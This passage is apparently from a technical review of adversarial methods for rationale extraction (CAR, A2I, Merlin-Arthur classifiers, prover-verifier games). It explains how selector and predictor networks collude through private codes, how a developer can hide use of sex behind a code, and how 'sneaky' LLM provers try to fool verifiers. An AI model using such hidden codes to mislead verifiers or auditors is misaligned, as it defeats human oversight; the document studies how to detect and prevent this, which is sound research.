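The simplified setting treats a review as a bag of words, in which order doesn't matter. It assumes that words occur independently of one another within a class, that the selectors choose each word separately, and that the discriminator and the counterfactual selector play perfectly.

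Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, make three objections to this theory. Its assumption that features are independent is unrealistic, because real features are correlated. Choosing one feature at a time, without context, rarely gives a useful rationale for text or images, where the meaning of a part depends on what surrounds it. The result is also not quantitative, so a developer can't use it to determine how informative the rationales are when the networks play imperfectly, as they always do. They also point out that CAR's experiments drop the one-at-a-time restriction, so the theory does not describe the tested system.

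Negation can cause a problem that wouldn't arise if a review were a bag of independent words. In their instructions to human evaluators, Chang and colleagues warn that blocking out one word of "This is not bad" can leave "This is bad". A counterfactual selector can leave out "not" from a positive review in the same way. The discriminator then learns that "bad" also comes from positive reviews, so the word becomes weaker evidence of a negative opinion, even though the reviewer never called anything bad.

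Other gaps in the theory are less worrying. For example, it doesn't cover the first-word and last-word code, because it treats a review as a bag of words, which has no order. But the basic argument still applies, since a hostile selector can pick the first word of any review.

### How well CAR worked

On beer reviews, with a little over 10% of the words selected, CAR had a higher F1 than the original 2016 design on appearance (59.9 versus 56.2) and palate (50.9 versus 47.5), but a lower one on aroma (40.1 versus 57.3). For every method, the researchers tried five values of each setting and reported the best test score, so all of these scores are somewhat inflated.

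The CAR paper suggests that CAR did badly on aroma because the passages people marked often mix praise and criticism, whereas CAR's positive rationale should contain only praise. The paper's human evaluation points to another problem. Crowd workers saw only the selected words and guessed both the sentiment and the aspect being discussed. For aroma, CAR's rationales led them to the right sentiment 81% of the time, against 72% for the original design, but to the right aspect only 48% of the time, against 70%. CAR was often picking words that had the right sentiment but described a different aspect. Its loss allows this, since any word that is more common in one class helps the factual selector, wherever in the review it comes from.

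The gains were larger on Amazon reviews that listed pros and cons separately. F1 rose from 29.5 to 43.6 for books and from 31.3 to 46.4 for electronics. This test suits CAR because the correct rationale was the text after "pros:" for a positive label and the text after "cons:" for a negative one, so a method that mixes the two scores lower.

None of these experiments tests collusion directly. They show that an adversarial game can produce sensible rationales, but the claim that it eliminates codes rests on the theory.

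### A2I: how selection creates a link that the data lacks

Liu and colleagues returned to the idea in 2025 with A2I ("attack to inspection and instruction"), a method that keeps the original design and adds a single attacker. They also explain more precisely how codes arise.

The selector and predictor are supposed to find the part of the input that says most about the label. In the notation of information theory, they look for the rationale Z with the lowest H(Y|Z), the uncertainty that remains about the label Y once Z is known. Estimating this requires pairs of rationales and labels, and the only pairs available are those that the current selector, g, produces. The model therefore measures H(Y|Z, g) and treats it as H(Y|Z). The two can differ, because

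Y ⊥ Z does not imply Y ⊥ Z | g

where ⊥ means "is independent of". Two fair coins work the same way. Each toss is independent of the other, but if someone reveals that the coins matched, either one gives away the other.

Suppose 100 positive and 100 negative reviews all contain both a comma and a period. Early in training, the selector happens to pick the period from 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones, and the comma from the rest. Half of the reviews containing a period are positive, but 60% of the periods the selector picks come from positive reviews, so the predictor learns to lean towards positive when it receives a period. The selector can then lower the loss by picking periods from more of the positive reviews and fewer of the negative ones. At 80 and 20, the measured uncertainty about the label has fallen from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, and the period looks like fairly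 good evidence.

To study this fault on its own, Liu and colleagues use the decorrelated version of the beer reviews.

Their random-selection test supports only part of this account. A predictor trained on random fragments reached about 95% training accuracy, compared with about 58% for a full-text predictor, which shows how readily a predictor fits meaningless text. But the selector in this test ignored the label and so could not have encoded it in its selections, which means the test is not evidence that a selector can create a correlation.

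### The attacker's loss and the 50/50 answer

The attacker, like the selector, processes the whole review and outputs a mask. Call its selection Z_A, and let P(·) be the predictor's output. For two classes, the attacker minimises

H(1 − Y, P(Z_A))

where H is now the cross-entropy between a target and the predictor's output. The target 1 − Y is the wrong label, so the attacker's loss is low when the predictor is confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues call this step inspection, because a successful attack suggests that the predictor has learned a pattern that also occurs in the opposite class.

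The instruction step changes the predictor. The selector and the predictor still minimise the usual prediction error, but the predictor has an extra term:

H(Y, P(Z)) + H([0.5, 0.5], P(Z_A))

The second term is lowest when the predictor gives each of the two classes a probability of 0.5 on whatever the attacker selected. The reasoning is that a period is equally common in both classes, so a predictor that receives only a period should favor neither. With n classes, the target probability is 1/n for each, and the attacker aims at a randomly chosen wrong class.

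Suppose the predictor gives a lone period a 0.95 probability of being positive. The attacker picks the period from a negative review and incurs a loss of only 0.05. For the predictor, the second term is then −½ ln 0.95 − ½ ln 0.05, or about 1.52, compared with a minimum of 0.69. Gradient descent lowers the 0.95, so the selector gains less from picking a period from a positive review.

Each round of training first updates the selector and predictor with the attacker fixed, then updates the attacker with the other two fixed. No gradient from the 50/50 term reaches the attacker, which would otherwise learn to pick harmless words. After training, the developer no longer needs the attacker, and the model works like any other select-then-predict model.

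Liu and colleagues prove that, if the attacker can be any function, a suitable one exists whenever the predictor relies on a pattern that is independent of the label. In practice, the attacker is a network of the same type as the selector and has to learn the attack from data, so it may miss a pattern that an unrestricted attacker could exploit.

### Why real evidence keeps at least 0.75

The attacker may pick real evidence. For example, a review with a negative appearance rating may still contain some praise for the beer's looks. If the attacker selects that praise, the predictor learns to output 50/50 for a phrase it should count as positive.

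The harm turns out to be limited. Take 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, and suppose again that "thick lacing" appears in 30% of the positive ones and 5% of the negative ones. In the worst case, the selector picks it from all 300 positive reviews and the attacker picks it from all 50 negative ones. Let f be the probability of a positive label that the predictor gives to this phrase. Each of the 300 adds −ln f to the loss. Each of the 50 adds −½ ln f − ½ ln(1 − f). The total is

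−325 ln f − 25 ln(1 − f)

which is lowest at f = 325/350, or about 0.93. In general, if P₁ is the share of positive reviews that contain the phrase and P₂ the share of negative ones,

f = 1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

Liu and colleagues assume only that positive phrases are at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, so P₁ ≥ P₂. The predictor's confidence that the phrase is positive is lowest when the two are equal, at 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, so it still labels the phrase positive.

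However, this formula does not depend on what the phrase means. A period appears in every review of both classes, so P₁ and P₂ are both 1, and f is again 0.75. If the selector keeps picking periods from positive reviews while the attacker picks them from negative ones, the predictor will keep labelling periods positive instead of settling at 50/50, and its labels for the selector's rationales will still be correct.

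The attack therefore increases the loss from using a code but doesn't rule the code out. With a period as the rationale, the prediction loss on a positive review is −ln 0.75, or 0.29, whereas without an attacker it could approach zero. With "thick lacing", the loss is 0.07. Switching to that phrase would therefore lower the loss, but the selector will switch only if it tries the phrase during training and the predictor has learned what the phrase means. This is the interlocking problem again, and A2I has no separate mechanism for it.

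Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learnable Game-theoretic Policy Optimization for Data-centric Self-explanation Rationalization*, argue that bad rationales persist mainly because the selector stops exploring once the predictor rewards what it already picks. They criticise methods that add penalties to the predictor, such as FR and A2R, because a penalty's weight is hard to tune and the penalty may create new places for training to get stuck. Their own method, PoRat, has no attacker. At intervals during training, it freezes the selector and updates the predictor, then freezes the predictor and updates the selector, and then updates both together. They report F1 gains of up to 8.1% over the best earlier methods. Their objection about tuning has less force against A2I, which adds the 50/50 term at full weight, but their objection about getting stuck applies to A2I as much as to the other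 methods. The experiments don't show which approach is better, because the comparison on the raw beer reviews includes FR and InvRat but neither CAR nor A2I.

### What the attack found

Liu and colleagues measured how often the attacker flipped the predictor's label on the three beer aspects. When they trained an attacker alongside the original design without teaching the predictor to resist, the attacker succeeded very often, which they take as proof that the predictor had learned meaningless patterns. When they added the 50/50 term, the success rate settled near 50%.

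The intended result is an attack that works half the time, which would be alarming in most security research. The predictor has to output one of two labels, so if it favors neither label based on the attacker's words, its output will be wrong about half the time.

The high success rate against the original design is more ambiguous than Liu and colleagues suggest, because it does not measure collusion alone. Beer reviews cover several aspects, and CAR's example review rates the appearance positively but says "this sucks" about the taste. An attacker could flip the label by selecting that remark, even if the selector and predictor shared no code. Liu and colleagues discuss such cases and rightly argue that the attack helps there too, since it teaches the predictor to treat complaints about taste as neutral evidence about appearance.

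The 50% figure is stronger evidence. If the predictor had settled at 0.75 on a period, the attacker could have succeeded almost every time by picking periods from negative reviews. The attacker succeeded much less often, so the trained models seem to have moved away from codes that it could find. A harder test would freeze the finished predictor and train a new attacker against it, because the predictor may have adapted to the particular attacker it was trained with.

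Such adaptation could be easier because the two selectors face different limits. Liu and colleagues penalise the selector for choosing scattered words, but they let the attacker choose them freely because meaningless patterns are often scattered. The predictor could in principle learn to answer 50/50 whenever the words are scattered and still respond to a code made of continuous phrases. CAR's theory avoids this by placing the same limits on both selectors.

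### Effects on the rationales

A2I improved agreement with human-marked rationales in every text setting that Liu and colleagues tried with their standard small networks. These are the F1 scores with about 10% of the words selected:

| Dataset | Original design | Original + A2I | FR | FR + A2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Beer, aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
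| Beer, palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| Hotel, location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 |

The appearance scores are better than they seem. People marked 18.5% of the words in those reviews, so a model that selects only 10% can't score above about 70, even if people marked every word it selects.

Liu and colleagues also ran the beer experiments with 20% and 30% of the words selected. Across all 12 text settings, A2I added an average of 5.2 points to the original design and 2.5 points to FR, in which the selector and predictor share an encoder. The smaller gain on FR is consistent with the two methods partly fixing the same fault, but neither fully replaces the other. On aroma with 20% of the words selected, the original design with A2I scored 54.5, while FR with A2I scored 71.2.

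The largest improvement was on hotel service, where F1 rose by 13.6 points. Accuracy would not have revealed this improvement, because accuracy slipped from 97.5% to 97.0%. The baseline for hotel service is also the least reliable, because the hotel scores for the original design and FR come from the earlier FR paper rather than a new run.

All the text results use one random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Liu and colleagues took the seed from FR's code and argue that a consistent gain across 12 settings can't be luck. The consistency does make it likely that A2I helps. But the settings share datasets and a seed, so they are not 12 independent trials, and a gain of one or two points in any single setting means little. The graph experiments, in which the model selects parts of a network diagram, give some idea of the noise because they average over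 five seeds. On one dataset, A2I raised the original design's F1 from 36.4 to 40.0, with standard deviations of 3.8 and 2.5. On the other, it raised F1 from 43.2 to 44.6, with standard deviations of 3.6 and 2.5. Liu and colleagues say training is less stable on graphs than on text, so the text results may be less noisy.

A2I still selects rationales poorly with larger language models. With BERT in place of the small networks and 10% of the words selected, it raised FR's F1 from 26.4 to 33.6 on appearance, from 34.8 to 40.5 on aroma and from 30.9 to 33.3 on palate. DR, which slows the predictor's learning, had reached 85.0 with BERT on appearance, but it must have selected more than 10% of the words to score that high, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Even so, A2I's 33.6 on appearance is less than half the highest F1 possible when selecting 10% of the words, so the attacker did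 not solve whatever goes wrong with large networks.

It is also unclear whether A2I improves on CAR, because Liu and colleagues did not test CAR and each paper compares its method with its own run of the original design. CAR gained 3.7 points on appearance and 3.4 on palate but lost 17.2 on aroma, while A2I at 10% gained on all three.

### What this attacker may and may not do

The attacker in A2I can select any words in the review, adjacent or not, up to roughly as many as the selector does. It can drop "not" and keep "bad", but it can't add, change or move words.

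This restriction suits the fault A2I is meant to repair, because a code between selector and predictor consists of choices from genuine text, and an attacker can expose it by making other choices from genuine text. But the restriction also leaves A2I with little effect on correlations already in the data. In the raw beer reviews, the attacker will seldom find praise for the taste in a review with a negative appearance rating, so the predictor will go on treating such praise as evidence about appearance. Wäldchen and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their adversarial design, the Merlin-Arthur classifier.

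A2I's attack differs from tampering with the input. Zhang and colleagues aimed their meaningless string at the selector, whereas A2I's attacker targets the predictor and succeeds only if the label changes. An attack that left the label correct would count as a failure under A2I's loss, even if it replaced the whole rationale with nonsense. The selector also processes only unaltered reviews during A2I training, so it isn't trained to ignore inserted text.

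## Measured guarantees from the Merlin-Arthur classifier

Wäldchen and colleagues designed the Merlin-Arthur classifier to give developers a figure for how informative the finished model's rationales are. The developer measures two rates, completeness and soundness, and a theorem converts them into a minimum for how much the rationales reveal about the class. CAR and A2I both train the predictor against a hostile selector, but neither provides such a figure.

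The design comes from interactive proofs in complexity theory, where a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. In the classifier, Merlin is the helpful selector, Morgana the hostile one, and Arthur the predictor. Each selector picks a limited part of the same input, and Arthur receives each part with no indication of which selector picked it. Arthur can name a class or answer "don't know". Answering "don't know" counts as a failure only if Merlin picked the part.

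### How the game breaks a private code

Wäldchen and colleagues explain the game with photographs of boats and islands. Sea and sky appear equally often in both classes, so neither is evidence for a class. Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur can still settle on a code in which Merlin shows a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Once Morgana joins the training, the code breaks down in four stages:

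1. Morgana shows Arthur the sky from a photograph of a boat, and Arthur answers "island". The sea from a photograph of an island gets the answer "boat".
2. These errors raise Arthur's loss, so Arthur learns to answer "don't know" to a patch of sea or sky.
3. Arthur can't distinguish Merlin's patches from Morgana's, so it answers "don't know" to Merlin's as well, and the code stops working.
4. Merlin's loss now falls only if it selects something that Morgana can't find in the other class, such as the boat itself.

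Arthur can decline to choose a class as a third answer, so a well-trained Arthur should rarely name the wrong one. This makes the attack rate easier to interpret than in A2I, where an attack succeeds half the time even when the method works as intended.

Let p_c be the probability that Arthur gives to the correct class and p₀ the probability of "don't know". Arthur minimises

(1 − γ) · [−log p_c] + γ · [−log(p_c + p₀)]

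where the first bracket applies to Merlin's selection and the second to Morgana's. Merlin tries to lower the first bracket and Morgana to raise the second. The developer sets γ, usually above 0.5, so that resisting Morgana counts for more than agreeing with Merlin. One Arthur, one Merlin and one Morgana cover all the classes, whereas CAR needs three networks for each.

### What earlier prover-verifier games assumed

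Training may not reach the fourth stage. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, studied this problem in a simpler game, with one prover that argues for "yes" whatever the correct answer is. They found that the outcome depends on the order of play. If the prover commits to a strategy first, its best choice is to send uninformative messages, since informative ones would help the verifier reject false claims. If the verifier learns the case and its answer before committing, it can state the answer and ignore the prover. A reliable protocol is a stable outcome in only three of the eight orders they compared. In one of those three, where both sides commit at once, it is also stable for the verifier to ignore the prover.

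Anil and colleagues also ran the harder test that A2I lacks: they froze the trained verifier and went on optimising the prover against it. In one task, each image contained a small red or blue plus sign. The verifier could inspect only part of the image, and the prover suggested where to look while always arguing for the same colour. A verifier trained against this prover accepted every true claim and resisted every false one. When the researchers optimised the messages directly instead of the prover, its score for resisting false claims was still 0.99. A verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover scored 0 in both tests. (The results call this score precision, but a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero. The figure must be specificity, the share of false claims rejected, which is the word in the captions.)

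The theory behind these results assumes that a perfect protocol exists, which is reasonable for finding a plus sign. But Wäldchen and colleagues point out that for many classification problems, no short selection proves the class beyond doubt, so some errors will remain however long training lasts. Their theorem allows for those errors and applies to the three players at any point in training, whether or not it has converged.

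### What the theorem measures

The theorem is about precision. Among all inputs in the data that contain a given rationale, its precision is the share that belong to the same class as the input Merlin took it from. On balanced data, a period has a precision of 0.5, while "thick lacing" has a precision of 0.86 with the frequencies in the earlier example. Average precision is the mean over all of Merlin's selections.

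The count includes inputs from which Merlin selected something else, so a private code can't inflate it. This deals with the fault that Liu and colleagues describe, where the selector creates a correlation that the data lacks. But precision is hard to measure directly, because a rationale of any length seldom occurs twice. The theorem estimates it from other quantities:

- The completeness error, ε_c, is the share of inputs on which Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's selection.
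- The soundness error, ε_s, is the share on which Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong class. For both errors, the developer takes the figure for whichever class does worse.
- The relative success rate, α, compares the two selectors on inputs that contain a rationale Merlin has used successfully. It is Morgana's success rate on such inputs from the wrong class, divided by Merlin's on such inputs from the right class.
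- The asymmetric feature correlation, κ, describes the data. It is high if some set of features crowds into a few inputs of one class but spreads thinly over many inputs of the other. A feature here is any part of an input that a selector may pick.
- The class imbalance, B, is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller.

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

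Suppose both errors are 0.05 and α and B are 1. If κ is also 1, the fraction is 0.05/(0.95 + 0.05) = 0.05, and precision is at least 0.90. If κ is 6, the fraction is 0.30/(0.95 + 0.30) = 0.24, and the guaranteed precision drops to 0.71.

Precision also gives a minimum for information. With balanced classes, a person who knows nothing about an input is uncertain about its class by 1 bit. A rationale with precision p leaves an uncertainty of at most

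H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.90 this is 0.47 bits, so the rationales supply at least 0.53 bits on average. Because κ and α enter the bound only as κ/α, a Morgana half as successful as Merlin does the same damage as a doubling of κ. With both errors still at 0.05 and balanced classes, the guarantee weakens as follows:

| κ/α | Minimum precision | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
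| 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.40 bits |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.13 bits |
| 15.5 | 0.50 | 0 bits |

A finite test set weakens the guarantee further. Wäldchen and colleagues derive a margin to add to each measured error, and its size depends on the number of test inputs. For 1,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.047. If both measured errors were 0.05 and κ/α = 1, this would lower the guaranteed precision from 0.90 to 0.81.

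### Fish and fruit

A small invented dataset shows why the bound needs κ. One class has six images that each show a different fish, and a seventh that shows six fruits. The other class has six images that each show one of those fruits, and a seventh that shows all six fish.

Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur answers accordingly. This strategy fails only on the two crowded images. In the image of six fruits, Merlin has no fish to show, and Morgana can show any of the fruits to make Arthur answer wrongly. Each error is therefore 1/7. Yet every fish appears in exactly one image of each class, so a particular fish is equally likely to come from either class, and precision is 0.5.

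The mismatch arises because soundness is measured over inputs, while precision is measured for individual features. The crowded image gives Morgana only one success, but it lowers the precision of six fruits. Here κ is 6, and the bound correctly guarantees a precision of only 0.36. A developer who assumed that κ was 1 would have calculated a minimum of 0.71, which is too high. Adding more fish and fruits can make both errors arbitrarily small without fixing the problem. With 99 of each, both errors fall to 1%, but each rationale is still worthless as evidence.

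A second theorem doesn't depend on κ, but its guarantee covers only part of the data. If Arthur and Morgana play perfectly, and Merlin's strategy fails or is open to attack on a fraction ε of the inputs, then there is a subset containing at least 1 − ε of the data on which Merlin's selections completely determine the class. In the fish and fruit example, that subset is the twelve images with a single item. However, a user who sees one fish can't tell whether the image belongs to the subset.

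Complement control, in which a second predictor tries to find the label in the unselected part, fails on the same dataset. Once Merlin selects the fish in a single-fish image, the second predictor has nothing left to use. It can succeed only on the two crowded images, so the selection looks excellent under complement control.

Text allows another trick, which Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate with four film reviews. These four have the structure they describe:

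| Review | Label | Selected | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was good | positive | good | The film was |
| The film was not good | negative | The, good | film was not |
| The film was bad | negative | bad | The film was |
| The film was not bad | positive | The, bad | film was not |

The selector uses "The" as a private sign for "not". The predictor can label all four reviews correctly, and the complement predictor can do no better than chance because each leftover occurs once in each class. Each selection also occurs once in each class, so none of them is evidence. Morgana would expose this code by selecting "good" alone from the second review, which makes Arthur predict "positive". A similar selection works on each of the other three, so the soundness error is 100%. The researchers don't claim that such codes are likely in practice, and note that the selected words overlap with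 the informative ones.

They also explain why Arthur has to judge each selection by itself. In debate, a proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, the judge receives both sides' arguments together. For some datasets, a judge that receives two uninformative features together can identify the exact input they came from and recall its class. Merlin and Arthur could then cooperate perfectly without any informative feature.

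### A developer who hides the use of sex

The theory predicts that a developer can't hide discrimination as long as soundness stays high. Wäldchen and colleagues tested this on census records by training a classifier to accept men and reject women. Merlin could show Arthur one attribute per person. To imitate a dishonest developer, they added a penalty, β, to Merlin's loss whenever it showed the person's sex. They removed marital status and relationship from the records because both are closely tied to sex.

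Without a soundness requirement or a penalty, Merlin showed the person's sex and the classifier discriminated openly. With the penalty β set to 3.5, Merlin stopped showing it and used a code instead: education for men and working hours for women. Arthur could ignore the level of education and infer the person's sex from which attribute Merlin selected. A rejected female applicant would have been given her working hours as the explanation.

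The researchers then trained Arthur to reach a soundness of at least 90%. Morgana could now select working hours for a man or education for a woman, which made the code useless. With β still at 3.5, Merlin went back to showing the person's sex despite the penalty. At β = 10 it hid the person's sex again, but accuracy fell to 0.45. Accuracy can fall below the 0.5 expected from a coin toss because "don't know" counts as a wrong answer.

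Popular methods for explaining already trained models offered no such protection. The researchers trained ordinary networks to use sex while keeping its importance score low, one for each of six methods, including Integrated Gradients and DeepLift. Each network predicted sex with more than 98% accuracy, but none of the methods strongly highlighted the attribute.

However, this protection does not prevent discrimination through attributes that are correlated with sex. When the researchers put marital status and relationship back into the records and kept β at 10, Merlin mostly showed relationship, and the classifier discriminated with 71% accuracy. This is consistent with the theory, since relationship is informative about sex. Even without those two attributes, an ordinary network that received everything except sex predicted it with 75% accuracy, mainly from education and working hours.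 The drop to 0.45 is therefore probably due in part to Merlin being limited to one attribute. If Merlin could show several, it might have discriminated through real correlations without a code.

Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could require high completeness and soundness from hiring software and let an auditor test it with their own Morgana. The audit would treat the software's past decisions as the correct classes. This fits the experiment, where both selectors searched for the best attribute using the person's true class. Completeness in the experiment therefore measures how well Merlin can support a known decision, which isn't quite the same as accuracy on a new applicant.

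### Checking the bound on handwritten digits

To compare the bound with the true value, the researchers needed data in which the same rationale occurs many times. They used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and trained classifiers to tell 2 from 4 and 6 from 9. In one example, 13 images contained the pixels that Merlin selected from a 4, and all 13 were 4s.

Averaged over ten training runs, the calculated lower bound stayed below the measured precision in every setting. The bound was close to the measured precision when Merlin could show many pixels but dropped sharply for very small selections. One reason is that Arthur tended to stop identifying one of the two digits when he received few pixels, and the bound uses the completeness of the worse class. The bound was also too low when Merlin was a trained network and Morgana a search procedure, because Morgana could optimise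 on each test image while Merlin could only use what it had learned in training.

Wäldchen and colleagues take the result as evidence that κ/α is modest on this data. This evidence is weak because almost any bound would hold where the measured precision is close to 1.

A second experiment, on the digits 1 to 5, comes closer to measuring collusion than the F1 scores in earlier work do. It calculates how uncertain the class is among all images that contain Merlin's selected pixels, then compares this with the most uncertainty compatible with Arthur's error rate. If the pixels leave 1 bit of uncertainty but Arthur makes no mistakes, the missing bit of information must have come from Merlin's choice of pixels.

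Without Morgana, Arthur's error rate stayed low as the selections shrank, even though the pixels themselves became less informative, because Merlin and Arthur were using the choice of pixels as a code. When the researchers added Morgana and kept the soundness error below 5%, the information passed by that choice fell to zero. Arthur's error rate then rose for small selections, as it should when a few pixels don't contain enough evidence.

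### Where the guarantee rests on assumptions

Nobody can yet measure κ on realistic data. Wäldchen and colleagues prove only that it can't exceed the number of different selections that one input allows. For a beer review of 143 tokens with 14 selected, that limit is about 10¹⁹, while the bound in the table above became uninformative when κ reached 15.5. They give two reasons to expect smaller values in practice. The first is that Merlin and Arthur have to learn their strategy from training data, and an intricate set of features is unlikely to work on new inputs. The second is a conjecture that if κ is hard to calculate for a dataset, it is also hard for Merlin to exploit. A developer who reports a precision of 0.90 is relying on these reasons, which are sensible but unproven.

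The other unknown is α, which matters most in an audit. If the auditor's Morgana succeeds only a tenth as often as Merlin, measured errors of 0.05 guarantee a precision of 0.61 at κ = 1, instead of 0.90. Such a gap could arise if a hiring company has more computing power than its regulator. In the worst case, no practical Morgana is strong enough. The researchers describe a dataset in which Merlin's code for one class is a set of pixels whose values add up to a fixed number. In images of that class, only those pixels are nonzero, so Merlin finds them immediately. Images of the other class contain the same pixels among many others, so Morgana would have to solve the subset sum problem to find them, and no fast general method for that is known. Arthur would be right every time and Morgana would almost never succeed, even though the rationales for the first class would be uninformative.

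Small tables of data are easier to deal with. The original census records have 14 attributes, which allow 3,432 selections of seven. Morgana can try them all, so an auditor doesn't need to worry about its strength, though κ is still unknown. Data in credit, recruitment and criminal justice is often about this size.

High precision also doesn't establish causation. In the raw beer reviews, Merlin could select praise for the taste to support a rating for appearance and still meet the bound legitimately. The researchers argue that if a precise rationale makes no sense to a person, the dataset probably misrepresents the world and the rationale shows where, but this helps only if someone notices that the rationale is odd.

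Finally, the theorem covers two classes and assumes that each input belongs to exactly one of them.

### Selecting concepts instead of pixels

The first Merlin-Arthur experiments used small images and tables. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026) found that the pixel version breaks down on harder images, and moved the game from pixels to concepts. A separate, frozen model first describes each image by scores for named concepts or by the properties of its objects. For photographs, they used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and a vocabulary of 10,000 concepts. Merlin and Morgana each select 32 of these, and Arthur predicts the class from the selected scores alone. After training, Merlin doesn't receive the true class, so completeness equals ordinary accuracy.

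The comparison models are the pixel version and ResNet, a standard image classifier that gives no rationale. CLEVR-Hans contains computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and COCOLogic contains photographs sorted by logical rules. Each pair of figures gives completeness and soundness in percent.

| Dataset | Merlin-Arthur on pixels | Neural Concept Verifier | ResNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
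| CLEVR-Hans3 | 96.6 / 100.0 | 98.9 / 100.0 | 97.9 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 97.6 / 99.9 | 97.9 / 100.0 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.3 / 96.3 | 83.3 / 100.0 | 81.5 |
| COCOLogic | 42.6 / 97.7 | 75.4 / 97.9 | 65.8 |
| ImageNet | 35.1 / 99.7 | 67.0 / 99.9 | 76.0 |

The CIFAR-100 row shows why soundness means little by itself. The pixel version had a soundness of 96.3% but recognised only 15.3% of the images. An Arthur that always answered "don't know" would score 100% on soundness and 0% on completeness.

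The comparison also somewhat favors the new method. The pixel version could show only 32 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-100 image. CLIP had learned from a vast number of captioned images, so the lead over ResNet on CIFAR-100 and COCOLogic may come as much from CLIP as from the game. Even so, the concept version is the first to combine high completeness and high soundness on large photographs.

Turan and colleagues extend the theorem to many classes by comparing each class in turn with all the others, but they don't estimate κ or α or calculate the guaranteed precision. They present the theory as a way to understand the method. They also couldn't check precision directly, because exact combinations of CLIP scores almost never recur. They suggest that κ is at most the number of active concepts, but this limit appears to count single concepts. Merlin's rationale is a set of 32 concepts, and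 an input contains vastly more sets than concepts.

Another experiment tested spurious correlations. In one version of CLEVR-Hans, the training images contain shortcuts, such as grey cubes that always accompany one class, and the test images don't. When every training image contained the shortcut, the game gave no consistent advantage. On CLEVR-Hans3, test accuracy was 94.2% with the game and 95.0% for a similar concept model without it, although the paper states that its method did best in every setting. On CLEVR-Hans7, accuracy was 92.2% with the game and 90.7% without it. When 5% of the training images were free of the shortcut, accuracy was higher with the game on both datasets, at 98.9% against 96.1% on CLEVR-Hans3 and 96.2% against 95.2% on CLEVR-Hans7. This is consistent with the theory, because Morgana can discredit a grey cube only if grey cubes also appear in images of another class.

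### Later uses with language models

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), by Kirchner and colleagues, applies the earlier kind of game to language models. One model writes solutions to problems with known answers, in either a helpful or a "sneaky" role, and a verifier scores how convincing each solution is. A prover counts as verifiable if its solutions are always correct and convincing, and no sneaky prover from the same family of models can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution. The restriction to one family plays a role similar to α, because a stronger model might still fool the verifier. But the prover writes new text instead of selecting from an input, so the theorem about precision doesn't apply.

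*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to selection. Its Arthur is a language model that answers questions from a retrieved document. A program hides each sentence or word in turn and records how the probability of the correct answer changes. Merlin then hides the parts that matter least, while Morgana hides the parts whose removal makes a wrong answer most likely. Arthur learns to answer correctly from Merlin's version, and to either answer correctly or refuse on Morgana's.

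Three small models, with one to four billion parameters, were trained on three question-answering datasets. On Morgana's documents, they gave wrong answers 2 to 50 percentage points less often than the same models after ordinary fine-tuning, with similar accuracy on the full documents. The training didn't require anyone to label questions as unanswerable, because Morgana makes questions unanswerable by removing the evidence.

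*Bounding Hallucinations* also reports a guarantee of at least 0.3 bits out of a possible 1 on every dataset, counting only questions that the model answers correctly from the full document. This corresponds to a combined error of about 19%. However, the paper counts a correct answer on Morgana's document as a success, even though the language model may have memorised that answer during its original training. In a later article with the same title, Parcalabescu counts only a refusal as a success. With this stricter definition, wrong answers on documents without enough evidence fell by 18 to 20 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

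The guarantee is less secure than either text suggests. The formula that Deiseroth and colleagues use is the original bound with κ, α and B all assumed to be 1, and that assumption produces a false result for fish and fruit. Parcalabescu adds that their shortcut for choosing sentences closely matches an exhaustive search, and that any approximation can only make the reported figure too low. That is true of Merlin, since a better choice of evidence would raise completeness, but a weak Morgana finds fewer of the documents that would fool the model, which makes both the measured soundness and the guarantee too high.

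## The view that the selector must be stopped from encoding the answer

In the Merlin-Arthur classifier, Morgana has to find a private code before Arthur can learn to ignore it. Other researchers try to rule out such codes in advance. They trace the problem to the selector processing the whole input before choosing, which lets it work out the label first and then pass it on through the choice. Liu and colleagues built A2I on a related observation, that selection can create a link to the label that isn't in the data. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding formally in terms of conditional dependence.

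### One selected feature can carry the label

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain* that if a selector and predictor are trained together, their best solution selects at most one feature per input, even when the real evidence consists of several features. The proof assumes that the input fully determines the label, that there are no more classes than features, and that the training loss penalizes every selected feature.

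Take reviews of three words, each labelled negative, neutral or positive. The two networks can use this code:

| Label | Mask |
|---|---|
| negative | 1 0 0 |
| neutral | 0 1 0 |
| positive | 0 0 1 |

The predictor can ignore the selected word and read the label from its position. It then makes no errors, and each rationale adds only λ, the penalty for one word, to the loss. A real explanation of why "not very good" is negative needs at least "not" and "good", which add 2λ, so encoding the label by position gives a lower loss.

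The general proof relies on counting masks. With D features, there are D masks that select exactly one feature and one that selects none. If there are no more than D classes, each class can have its own mask. Prediction is then perfect, and any solution that selects more features incurs a higher penalty without improving accuracy.

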